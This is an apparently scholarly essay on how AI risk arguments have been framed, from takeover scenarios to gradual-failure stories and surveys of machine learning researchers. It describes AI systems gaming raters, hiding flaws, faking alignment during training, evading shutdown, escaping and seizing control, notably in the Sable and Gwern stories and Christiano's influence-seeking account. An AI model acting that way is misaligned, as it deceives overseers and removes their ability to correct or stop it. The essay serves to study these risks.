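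The company could make up for this by adding to its secret stock ten times as fast too. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same number of years ahead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars speeding up on the way onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. But if nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the gap in seconds closes quickly. Keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

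This correction still allows a single winner in two cases. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. A company, or the AI systems that had taken it over, might also gain control of a government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another part of the reading group, discussed the Spanish conquest of Mexico in a similar debate. One reader noted that a few hundred men had conquered an empire of millions. Others replied that disease and many local rebels had helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo added years later that an AI could find human allies too.

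Christiano joined the same discussion in 2014. He calculated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest share of the world's output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a government was more likely to seize such a firm's assets than the firm was to overpower the government. The main exception was a sudden change in the relative value of resources. If AI research abruptly became the world's most valuable activity, a company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

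The likelihood of one system winning therefore depends heavily on whether AI progress will include a discontinuity, a jump well beyond the earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts asked how often technologies make such jumps and whether AI is likely to be different. The group considered a large jump unlikely for a technology about which nothing special is known, and found the arguments that AI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

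### The AI Impacts conversations

In 2019 AI Impacts also interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that AI would be safe: Christiano, Davis, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and the economist Robin Hanson. All five seemed to expect progress without a discontinuity. Shah summarised four of the conversations, including his own, and reported that those four interviewees were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk.

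Shah thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra effort from people who work on long-term risks. He expected AI researchers to notice problems early and fix them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers. Asked to assume a discontinuous takeoff, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, though he stressed how confused he was about such a world. If both numbers are right, he gave a discontinuous takeoff at most about a 14 percent chance, because 14 percent of 70 percent is about 10 percent, which is his total risk. He and the pessimists therefore disagreed largely about sudden jumps.

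Gleave saw little reason to expect a jump, because AI seemed to be advancing through more computing power rather than fundamental insights. He gave about a 10 percent chance that making AI safe was as hard as MIRI believed. He still supported safety research, on the simpler grounds that some organisations were trying hard to build a technology that would transform the world, while the field put too little effort into making its systems reliable.

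Hanson thought human-level AI was probably centuries away, and that for now about a hundred people should be paying attention to the problem. He also worried that, although researchers might hold careful views, the "thousands" of fans AI safety had attracted would confidently predict doom, and that the public would learn to ignore the subject when doom failed to arrive. Christiano thought the case for AI risk was not yet very compelling, and that people would take it more seriously if someone made a better one.

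These conversations cannot show what machine learning researchers in general believed, because AI Impacts chose people for their optimism, and Christiano, Shah and Gleave already worked on AI safety. Much of their confidence also came from guesses about how people and institutions would behave, and expertise in machine learning does little to improve such guesses. The interviews are better evidence that someone can reject the classic scenario and still work on AI safety. Christiano, for instance, estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, and thought a determined effort could halve that loss.

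### The takeover retold in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares drew more on modern machine learning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than Bostrom had. They begin by explaining that a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, not from code that engineers write line by line, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. Evolution, they argue, "trained" humans to seek energy-rich food, yet humans invented sweeteners with no calories. A trained AI might likewise end up pursuing strange goals that only resemble what its developers rewarded. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and would be able to take them.

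The middle part of the book is a story that Yudkowsky and Soares present as one way a takeover could go, not as a forecast. A company called Galvanic has an AI named Sable that performs better the more chips it runs on. Before releasing it, Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for one night to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable uses part of that time to plan. Copies of it later escape, get money and find people to work for them. They then release an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the survivors come to rely on AI for treatments and labour.

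The virus serves a purpose that nanotechnology served in Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios. His old objection to pandemic scenarios doesn't apply here, because Sable keeps many people alive until it has robots to replace them.

Sable also differs from Bostrom's seed AI in the world it appears in, where other companies have systems nearly as good and AI is already part of everyday life. The story therefore keeps only half of what Garfinkel had called the "brain in a box", the sudden jump in ability, since Sable becomes dangerous in a single night. The book's argument has a similar divide between weak and strong AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough.

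Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to that division in "A non-review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*", published soon after the book came out. He praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying openly what they feared and what they wanted done about it. But he expected AI to become more capable step by step, with no single line between "before" and "after", so developers would have many chances to find out what works. Garfinkel had said much the same about Bostrom's version five years earlier.

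Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, liked the book more but was not persuaded that everyone would die, because Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to answer objections he considered crucial. He called its first two parts the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience, and thought the last part, on what to do, was poor. He recommended the book to the public anyway. In his endorsement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the scenario thought-provoking and worth exploring, but did not say that he believed it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also does machine learning research, had praised *Superintelligence* in 2014 and was far more enthusiastic about the new book than Bengio.

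Journalists disagreed at least as much as the researchers did. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the arguments appealing on the surface but fatally flawed. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine Asterisk, complained that the conclusion still seemed to need a sudden intelligence explosion, although Yudkowsky and Soares no longer argued for one at length. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered that the danger does not depend on speed, since people could also lose control to an AI that improved gradually. His answer defends the claim that superintelligence would be deadly, but it gives less support to the claim that engineers will get only one attempt, which is much easier to believe if the change is sudden.

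### What had changed by 2025

The best-known machine learning researcher to endorse a book of this kind was Russell in 2014 and Bengio in 2025. Bengio had become publicly worried in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and he attributed this to the unexpected progress of AI. Shlegeris had worked on AI safety for years. The 2025 book therefore cannot be what first persuaded either man, although its new story answered Garfinkel's complaint that the old one ignored how developers train AI.

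Barak's review is better evidence about the story itself, because it shows which objection remained. He objected to the sudden jump to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares had kept, rather than to vague abstractions or neglect of machine learning. He had more reason to object in 2025, because language models had improved in public over several years, roughly as Garfinkel had expected. A reviewer in 2014 could only guess whether useful, general and flawed systems would come before a superintelligence. By 2025 such systems had arrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares needed a new reason to think that the next step would be sudden.

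## Failure stories built from deep learning

Critics of both takeover books objected to the sudden jump in which one system overtakes everyone else. Since 2016, several researchers have described how AI could go wrong without such a jump, or tried to explain each step in terms of how developers train neural networks. They start from small faults, such as a robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. Some of their stories still end with people losing control of the world.

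### Accidents in an office

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of safety problems that others could start working on straight away (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). They observed that much of the public discussion had been about extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong goals. They thought accidents could be discussed without these scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

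By an accident they meant that a designer has a task in mind, but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated the five problems on their list with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
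- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that worked in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

A researcher can test possible solutions to these problems on existing systems. In the vase example, designers can't list everything a robot might break, so they could penalise it for any change in the room since the start. But that robot would also try to stop people from moving the furniture. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

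Amodei and colleagues allowed that AI might be dangerous on a larger scale, and they expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems became more capable and took on important jobs. A robot that disables its camera and a superintelligence that seizes control of its own reward have the same fault, with very different consequences. Amodei and colleagues used the robot as their example, which let other researchers work on reward hacking without taking a view on superintelligence.

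### A model trained on approval

Expert advice is harder to check than a cleaning robot's work, which anyone can judge by looking around the office. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. This rewards answers that look good to the raters, even when they are not the good answers the developers want.

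Suppose a company trains a model to tell water utilities which pipes to replace. Engineers rate its reports but can't dig up the pipes to check them. They give 5 points out of 10 to a report that admits to missing data. A report that hides the gap behind a confident estimate gets 9 points if the rater misses the problem and 0 if the rater spots it. On average, hiding the gap scores better unless raters spot at least four in nine of these reports. Training favours whatever scores well, so the model could learn to hide gaps without intending to deceive anyone.

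The company then tries to improve the model by penalising the errors its raters catch. At first, 20 of every 100 reports contain a serious error, which is obvious in half of them and subtle in the other half. The raters catch eight of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones, so they measure a failure rate of 9 percent. Under the penalties, the model gradually replaces obvious errors with subtle ones. If all 20 errors become subtle, the raters catch two, and the measured failure rate drops to 2 percent although the model makes as many errors as before.

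*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes this problem in general terms. When supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they notice, they can't easily tell whether the next model behaves better or has only learned which faults go unnoticed. In simple cases, researchers have seen models win approval without doing the task well. Human supervisors rewarded the simulated robot hand that Garfinkel mentioned when it only appeared to grasp a ball. Language models have also produced text that people rated badly, even though the network predicting their preferences scored it very highly. Researchers found the fault in both cases because they could check the result in another way, which the water company can't do quickly.

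Thousands of utilities buy the model, partly because of that 2 percent. Pipes last for decades, so for several years the utilities see only lower costs. They stop training engineers and rely on another model, trained on the same kind of approval, to check the reports. When mains begin to burst in many towns at once, nobody has an independent survey of the pipes, and few people still know how to make one. The utilities have to train engineers again while the mains are failing. The company could have corrected the error before it sold the model by digging up a few hundred pipes.

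A failure like the one at the water utilities could end civilisation only if it happened in many institutions at once, including those that people rely on to put things right. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the wide use of AI to delegating work to 100 billion employees. He said people would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The water utilities also lack alternatives, but they do not face this resistance, which the most alarming versions of the story add.

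### From bad measures to lost control

Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, had already described both versions in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by one malicious system.

The first part of his story is about goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no one can quickly measure whether the help was good. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of task. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. AI advisers might manipulate investors into thinking that their money is changing the world.

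For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, people would have to hand that job to AI as well, and that AI would have the same fault. Christiano did not expect a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and intellectuals would have reasonable arguments about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of company shareholders. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

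In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because people would then trust it and use it more. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. He worried that a great many goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what developers intend. But he also saw reason for hope, because training changes a system in small steps and might give it roughly the right goal before it was clever enough for influence-seeking to work.

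Influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful while people could still replace them. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems would fail and set off further failures. Humanity could no longer recover without the systems, so they would have no further reason to cooperate. People might also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and nobody carries it out.

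One commenter doubted this ending because the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. The commenter compared it to every national leader in the world launching a coup on the same day, which is possible but not likely. Another replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords at around the same time without much coordination. The two nearly agreed that the outcome depends on how much power each system has. It would be hard for enough systems to act together against the rest if each is about as powerful as a company, but fairly easy if each is as powerful as a country.

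### Deception and thought experiments

Readers have to imagine systems unlike any that existed in 2019 to accept the second part of Christiano's story. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-wrote the 2016 list, called this kind of reasoning the "Philosophy" approach, which considers very advanced systems and uses thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maker. He contrasted it with an "Engineering" approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and wrote that the median machine learning researcher has "~0% sympathy for Philosophy". He based this on his own impression of the field, which he had entered in 2011, rather than on a survey.

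Engineers and philosophers can worry about the same problem for different reasons. Steinhardt wrote that engineers take misaligned objectives seriously because of cases such as Facebook's recommendation system, and philosophers because of the arguments in *Superintelligence*. They disagree about the importance of other problems. For example, an engineer may spend years on the mistakes of self-driving cars, while a philosopher expects more data to fix them.

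Steinhardt tried to persuade engineers with their own kind of evidence. He argued that machine learning systems had repeatedly changed qualitatively as they grew, so anyone who took that record seriously should expect more surprises and not judge future systems by current ones alone. Under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, another essay in the series, a commenter objected that all of this evidence came from engineering, and that nothing showed that philosophers were better at predicting such changes. Steinhardt answered that each approach had its strengths. He thought the field relied on about 95 percent empiricism and 5 percent philosophy, and he recommended a more even split. He also thought that philosophers underrated experiments, which he expected to reveal a lot about future systems.

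Steinhardt's main example of a strange future failure, in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that helps it pursue some other goal later. He wrote that he usually starts out sceptical of such thought experiments. Remembering how unexpectedly abilities have emerged in the past removes some of his doubts, but others remain because the thought experiment does not fit well with what neural networks are.

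Ngo and colleagues built a longer argument on the same idea and tied most of its steps to published experiments. They complained that earlier writers on the danger had either reasoned in abstract terms or discussed deep learning only informally. Their argument starts with a model that has read much of the internet and then gone through RLHF, and has four steps:

1. The model learns to exploit the raters' mistakes, as in the water example. It also learns facts about itself and its training, so it can predict which faults people will notice. GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of difficult questions about such facts.
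2. The model acquires goals that carry over to new situations, and some of them are wrong. In one toy experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for opening boxes, and each box needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers reversed this, the agent went on collecting keys that it had no use for.
3. A model with an unwanted long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training. If it misbehaves, training will change its goal. If it behaves well, it keeps the goal and people give it more responsibility.
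4. Once people are using the model widely, it seeks resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. Raters make mistakes that models exploit, and agents learn the wrong goal in toy environments. For the third step, Ngo and colleagues cite a later experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave well in training and badly once the date had changed. Safety training often failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. But the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the chance of that happening in transformative AI below 1%.

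The argument reaches a conclusion close to that of the classic scenario. Ngo and colleagues thought recursive self-improvement might rapidly produce superhuman systems that seek power. They sketched two ways humanity might lose control. In one, AI assistants gradually take over the decisions of companies and other institutions. In the other, a few AI systems invent powerful new weapons, as in Yudkowsky's early stories. They acknowledged that the details were very hard to predict and that many of their concepts "remain abstract and informal".

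### Losing control to obedient machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) described a catastrophe that requires no deception. It argued that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose out to firms that don't. Workers then lose their income and their influence as consumers.

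States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue already have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues thought the same might be true of governments that rely on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that old limit on tyranny. Similarly, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but it might last much longer if AI systems could spread it.

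People would try to use one of these institutions to correct another, for example by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues replied that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. They distinguished a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but no longer decide anything important, from a worse one, in which AI activity bids up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

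The account of incentives is plausible, and oil states are a real but imperfect comparison. The extreme outcome is more speculative. It assumes that people who still have votes, property and laws will keep failing to protect themselves until they have lost all three. Kulveit and colleagues argued that competition between companies and between countries would put anyone who held back at a disadvantage. Competition has often had that effect, but governments have also banned profitable things and enforced the bans.

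### Speed and grounding

A failure story full of machine learning can be very fast, although people often describe these texts as the gradual alternative to the classic scenario. A gradual story can also say little about machine learning. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, has little deep learning in it, and its argument would work for any machines that were cheaper and better than people, however they were built.

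The writer Gwern Branwen provided the opposite combination in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story that tries to imagine a fast takeoff using only known kinds of neural networks and scaling effects. A researcher at an imaginary technology company starts a routine overnight experiment that happens to produce an unusually capable model. The model has read stories about hostile AI and begins to act like the AI in them. It escapes, gathers computing power and, in little more than a week, trains a successor that matches or surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. Nanomachines come next, but the story dismisses the usual version, a tiny machine that can take apart any molecule, as physically infeasible and replaces it with an ecosystem of simpler machines.

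Many of the technical details, such as a model suddenly mastering a group of tasks while its average score hardly changes, come from research of the time. But a story made of realistic parts can still be improbable as a whole. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the complete plot has about an 11 percent chance of happening. Gwern's narrator admits that the first breakthrough was unlikely. The same arithmetic applies to stories of gradual catastrophe. Christiano wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, but he was defending the general pattern, which can come true in many ways.

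| Text | How fast? | How much follows from deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's takeover scenario | Fast | Little; it relies on general arguments about intelligence and goals |
| Amodei and colleagues | No takeoff | Nearly all; researchers can test the problems on existing systems |
| *What failure looks like* | Gradual, perhaps with a sudden end | Some; Christiano said the worry about influence-seeking did not rest on details of training |
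| Ngo and colleagues | Either | Much of it, until AI starts to build better AI |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | Little; it relies on economics and political science |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* | About a week | Most of the individual steps, but not their combination |

Steinhardt's essays are missing from the table because they are about how to reason and do not tell a complete story. They rely heavily on evidence from deep learning, and they allow for sudden failures.

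A researcher who rejects Bostrom's scenario but takes Ngo and colleagues seriously must object to something besides fast takeoff, because both allow it. AI 2027, a later scenario, was a harder test of readers' preferences because it combined technical detail with great speed.

### Signs of acceptance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* quickly became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls it a "landmark paper" and works through its five problems in turn. By then, researchers had built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds that includes a test of whether an agent avoids irreversible side effects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the 2016 paper's cleaning robot and categories to introduce AI safety.

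Some later readers found the list too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as commonly cited, compares three of its problems with real cases, and focuses on what the original framework fails to address. These critics wanted more attention to real-world deployment, not a return to superintelligence.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* is a more informative case because it includes the loss of human control. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published it at ICLR, a leading peer-reviewed machine learning conference. Ngo worked at OpenAI, Chan was at Berkeley and Mindermann was at Oxford. The paper discusses recursive self-improvement and an AI takeover, and it mentions Yudkowsky by name, so its acceptance shows that these subjects did not automatically disqualify a paper by 2024. But it was a position paper, which reviewers can find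 worth discussing without believing its conclusion. ChatGPT had also been released between the first version and the conference, so the reviewers may have been responding to events as much as to the paper's careful framing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* had two machine learning professors among its six authors, David Krueger of the Montreal research institute Mila and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. Within months, other writers were treating its subject as a separate kind of risk, which made it easier to discuss but added no evidence that it would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI to job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities.

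Most of this acceptance came from people who already wrote about AI safety or ethics. Citations provide little information about researchers who never read such papers, and they can't be used to separate the effect of good framing from the reputation of authors who worked at Google or OpenAI. Interviewers later conducted a more direct test by showing machine learning researchers a set of texts, including Steinhardt's essay, and asking them to rate the texts.

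### What a milder story can hide

A researcher who knows the danger only from the cleaning robot example might reasonably conclude that the worst outcome is minor damage, such as a broken vase. Some readers similarly underestimated the danger described in *What failure looks like*. The news site Vox summarised it as a future of human irrelevance, in which people come to depend on persuasive machines. A commenter complained that Christiano's wording led readers to think his scenarios contained no robot armies, although AI systems would eventually control the world's military force and humanity could not fight back. Christiano agreed that the Vox article had made this mistake and that robot armies were "an important aspect of part II". He said that by "influence" he had also meant control of the military, and that he should change the word.

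Christiano's decision to leave the armies out helped him avoid sounding like *The Terminator*, but it also helped him explain the problem. He wrote that by the time robots were killing people, the chance to prevent it would be long gone, and that a sensible reader would not believe such a scene. He also feared that it would make the technical problem look too easy. Developers can probably train a system not to kill people, since raters would notice that in a video. It would be much harder to train a system to have good effects on the world that no rater can see.

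Gradual stories can also mislead readers about time, since a reader who remembers only the slow decline could easily assume that governments will have decades to respond. In the same discussion, Christiano admitted that the first part of his story was misleading in this way. He expected the period in which people slowly lose their grip to come shortly before an explosion of technology, and thought that a robot takeover might follow within about a year. Someone living through it might hardly notice the gradual stage. He had written in the post that fast takeoff would make everything worse, and that with a fast enough takeoff the same failures would happen inside one AI laboratory.

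Slow change does not guarantee a response. Christiano pointed out that people who deal promptly with every small failure may never get a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more. Steinhardt thought some failures would be absent from all existing systems and then appear too quickly for a wait-and-see approach to work. The water utilities had years to act, but for most of that time they could see no reason to in the charts.

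Critics also object that the gradual stories may be too pessimistic about everything except technology. Another commenter on Christiano's post expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, which would help them notice when a measure had gone wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while society breaks down. If millions of people lose their incomes, companies lose customers and governments lose taxpayers, and either loss could leave AI developers without the money they need for the next generation of systems. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that AI companies might sell to one another instead, but the companies would have to reach that point before their human customers ran out of money.

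## What researchers said when shown the arguments

Citations mostly reflect the views of people who already follow AI safety. Between 2022 and 2025, a few people presented the arguments directly to machine learning researchers, many of whom had never looked into the subject, and recorded which arguments the researchers liked, which they rejected, and whether hearing them changed anyone's mind. None of these projects set out to compare the classic scenario with a gradual one.

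### Eight readings and their ratings

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) describes a pilot study of about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2021. Each participant read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

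Machine learning researchers had written five of the eight introductions. Three of them, Steinhardt, Russell and Christiano, have appeared in earlier sections. The other two were Sam Bowman, who studies language models at New York University, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who wrote two more, were analysts at a charitable foundation. The eighth was a talk by Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford who ran the study with Collin Burns. Christiano's introduction was an overview of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It was not *What failure looks like*, his story of gradual failure.

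| Overall place | Reading | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (introduction and three essays) | 2 |
| 2 | Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | 6 |
| 3 | Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 1 |
| 4 | Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 7 |
| 5 | Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 |
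| 6 | Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* | 5 |
| 7 | Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | 3 |

Steinhardt came first on all three questions, while Carlsmith came last for liking and informativeness and tied with Cotra for last on agreement. Participants gave Steinhardt an average of 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A reader of the post calculated that a gap this large would occur by chance about 29 percent of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally. By the same method, two readings would have to differ by nearly 0.6 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Gates and Burns did no significance tests, but they treated Gates and Bowman as roughly tied, and did the same for Schulman and Russell.

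In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fears or existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), and they wanted the readings to be "realistic" and not "speculative". The three lowest-ranked readings, by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, were all popular with effective altruists. Gates and Burns concluded that such material may not work on machine learning researchers, who might respond better to short technical primers and lists of problems they could start on right away.

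### Why Cotra's essay did badly

Cotra's essay explains how training could produce deceptive alignment and why current methods might not detect it, but it came seventh, behind Russell's short 2014 essay, which hardly discusses training neural networks. A preference for arguments grounded in deep learning therefore doesn't fully explain the results.

One possible reason is that Cotra presents much of the argument as a parable. An eight-year-old inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it, but a dishonest candidate could pass any test the child can think of. The parable describes the problem of training on human approval quite accurately, but a reader who dislikes thought experiments may not care. Participants could also skip the section on how deep learning works, since they already knew that, and the parable would then have made up a larger share of what they read.

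Researchers may also have disliked Cotra's conclusion. Steinhardt mostly argues that machine learning systems change in surprising ways as they grow. A commenter on Gates's post pointed out that only part of the last of Steinhardt's four essays explains AI risk, and that an article on some other subject could have won. A researcher might rate their agreement with the claim that large models have surprised everyone at 6 out of 7, and with the claim that AI might permanently disempower humanity at 3. Those scores may be the researcher's opinions of two different claims, and better writing might not change either of them.

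However, Gates's talk came second, and Gates spends the first 23 minutes on recent progress in AI, researchers' forecasts and the case for existential risk. Gates then reports what other AI researchers said about those arguments in interviews. An audience may find an alarming claim easier to listen to when the speaker also presents their colleagues' objections. The participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them, though Gates doubted that this helped much, because they criticised the readings freely.

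The study can't separate these explanations, because the readings differed in too many ways at once. Participants could see who had written each one, and four of the top five authors worked in machine learning. Everyone also followed the same order, over sessions totaling three and a half hours. Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's essays and may have seemed weaker by comparison. Order can't explain everything, though, since Gates's talk was in the sixth of the seven sessions. Length probably mattered less. Gates and Burns used the first 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith instead of his long report, and they assigned 48 minutes of Gates's talk, which made it one of the longest items.

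Gates and Burns also did not ask whether any of the readings had changed participants' minds. Another commenter objected that the exercise assumed the arguments were right and only the presentation needed work. Someone else replied that AI researchers and effective altruists probably have different goals. A researcher who believed the risk was high but cared mainly about their own interests could still reasonably go on building AI. If so, even a reading that completely persuaded researchers might not change what they worked on.

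### What an hour's conversation changed

Gates had already asked about changes of mind in a larger project. In February and March 2022, they interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and colleagues recommended the other five. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* explains that Gates emailed researchers without an introduction and paid those who took part. Fewer than one in twenty accepted. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it probably appealed more to people who were sociable or wanted the money than to people already worried about AI.

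Gates began with the progress of neural networks since 2012 and asked whether AI would ever be able to do every human job, including a chief executive's. About three quarters of the researchers said at some point that it would, though many expected this to take more than 50 years. Gates then asked them to imagine telling an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers don't know how to turn such instructions into precise mathematical objectives, so the AI might pursue something its owners didn't intend.

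In the next part of the argument, the AI notices that its plans fail whenever someone switches it off. If people approve its decisions based on a one-page memo, it can leave out anything that might make them refuse. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the argument about unintended goals at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the one about avoiding shutdown. Some of them also objected, often saying that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or would test systems and add safeguards before releasing them. Others remarked that humans have badly aligned goals too. Seventeen thought people misusing AI was a bigger problem.

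Five or six months after interviewing them, Gates asked 86 researchers whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 82 replied, and 51 percent of those said yes. During the interviews, 24 of the 58 researchers with a recorded answer said they had changed their mind about something. That share is inflated, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. The researchers who said they had changed their mind were more likely to report a lasting effect later.

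The 51 percent figure is high for an hour's conversation with a stranger. But Gates asked only whether the researchers' beliefs had changed, not in which direction, so the figure doesn't show how many became more worried. About 45 percent of those who had accepted the argument about unintended goals reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 percent of the rest. Some of these sceptics may have moved towards Gates's view, while others may have found clearer reasons to reject it. There was also no comparison group who had talked to Gates for an hour about something else.

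Twelve people, or 15 percent of those who replied, said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of them had told Gates that they might be interested in alignment research. Thirteen others had said they were interested, usually if they could learn more or find a suitable question, but none of them reported doing anything new. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a researcher's expressed interest is a poor predictor of what they will do next.

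Gates concluded that researchers who might take up alignment work need to hear about specific projects close to their current work. They were asking themselves whether they had the freedom and skills to add such a project, rather than whether the philosophical case was sound.

### Opening with extinction

Marius Hobbhahn reached a similar conclusion while he was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations over several years, most of them with other doctoral students. They ranged from long discussions to brief chats beside a poster.

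He found that people took him less seriously when he began with the risk of extinction. They suspected he wanted attention, or was using an enormous possible loss to make up for a tiny probability. He understood this reaction because he has it himself when someone claims that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation. Unless they explain in detail how that could happen, he assumes it won't. He did better when he started with a technical problem, such as researchers' inability to see why a neural network does what it does.

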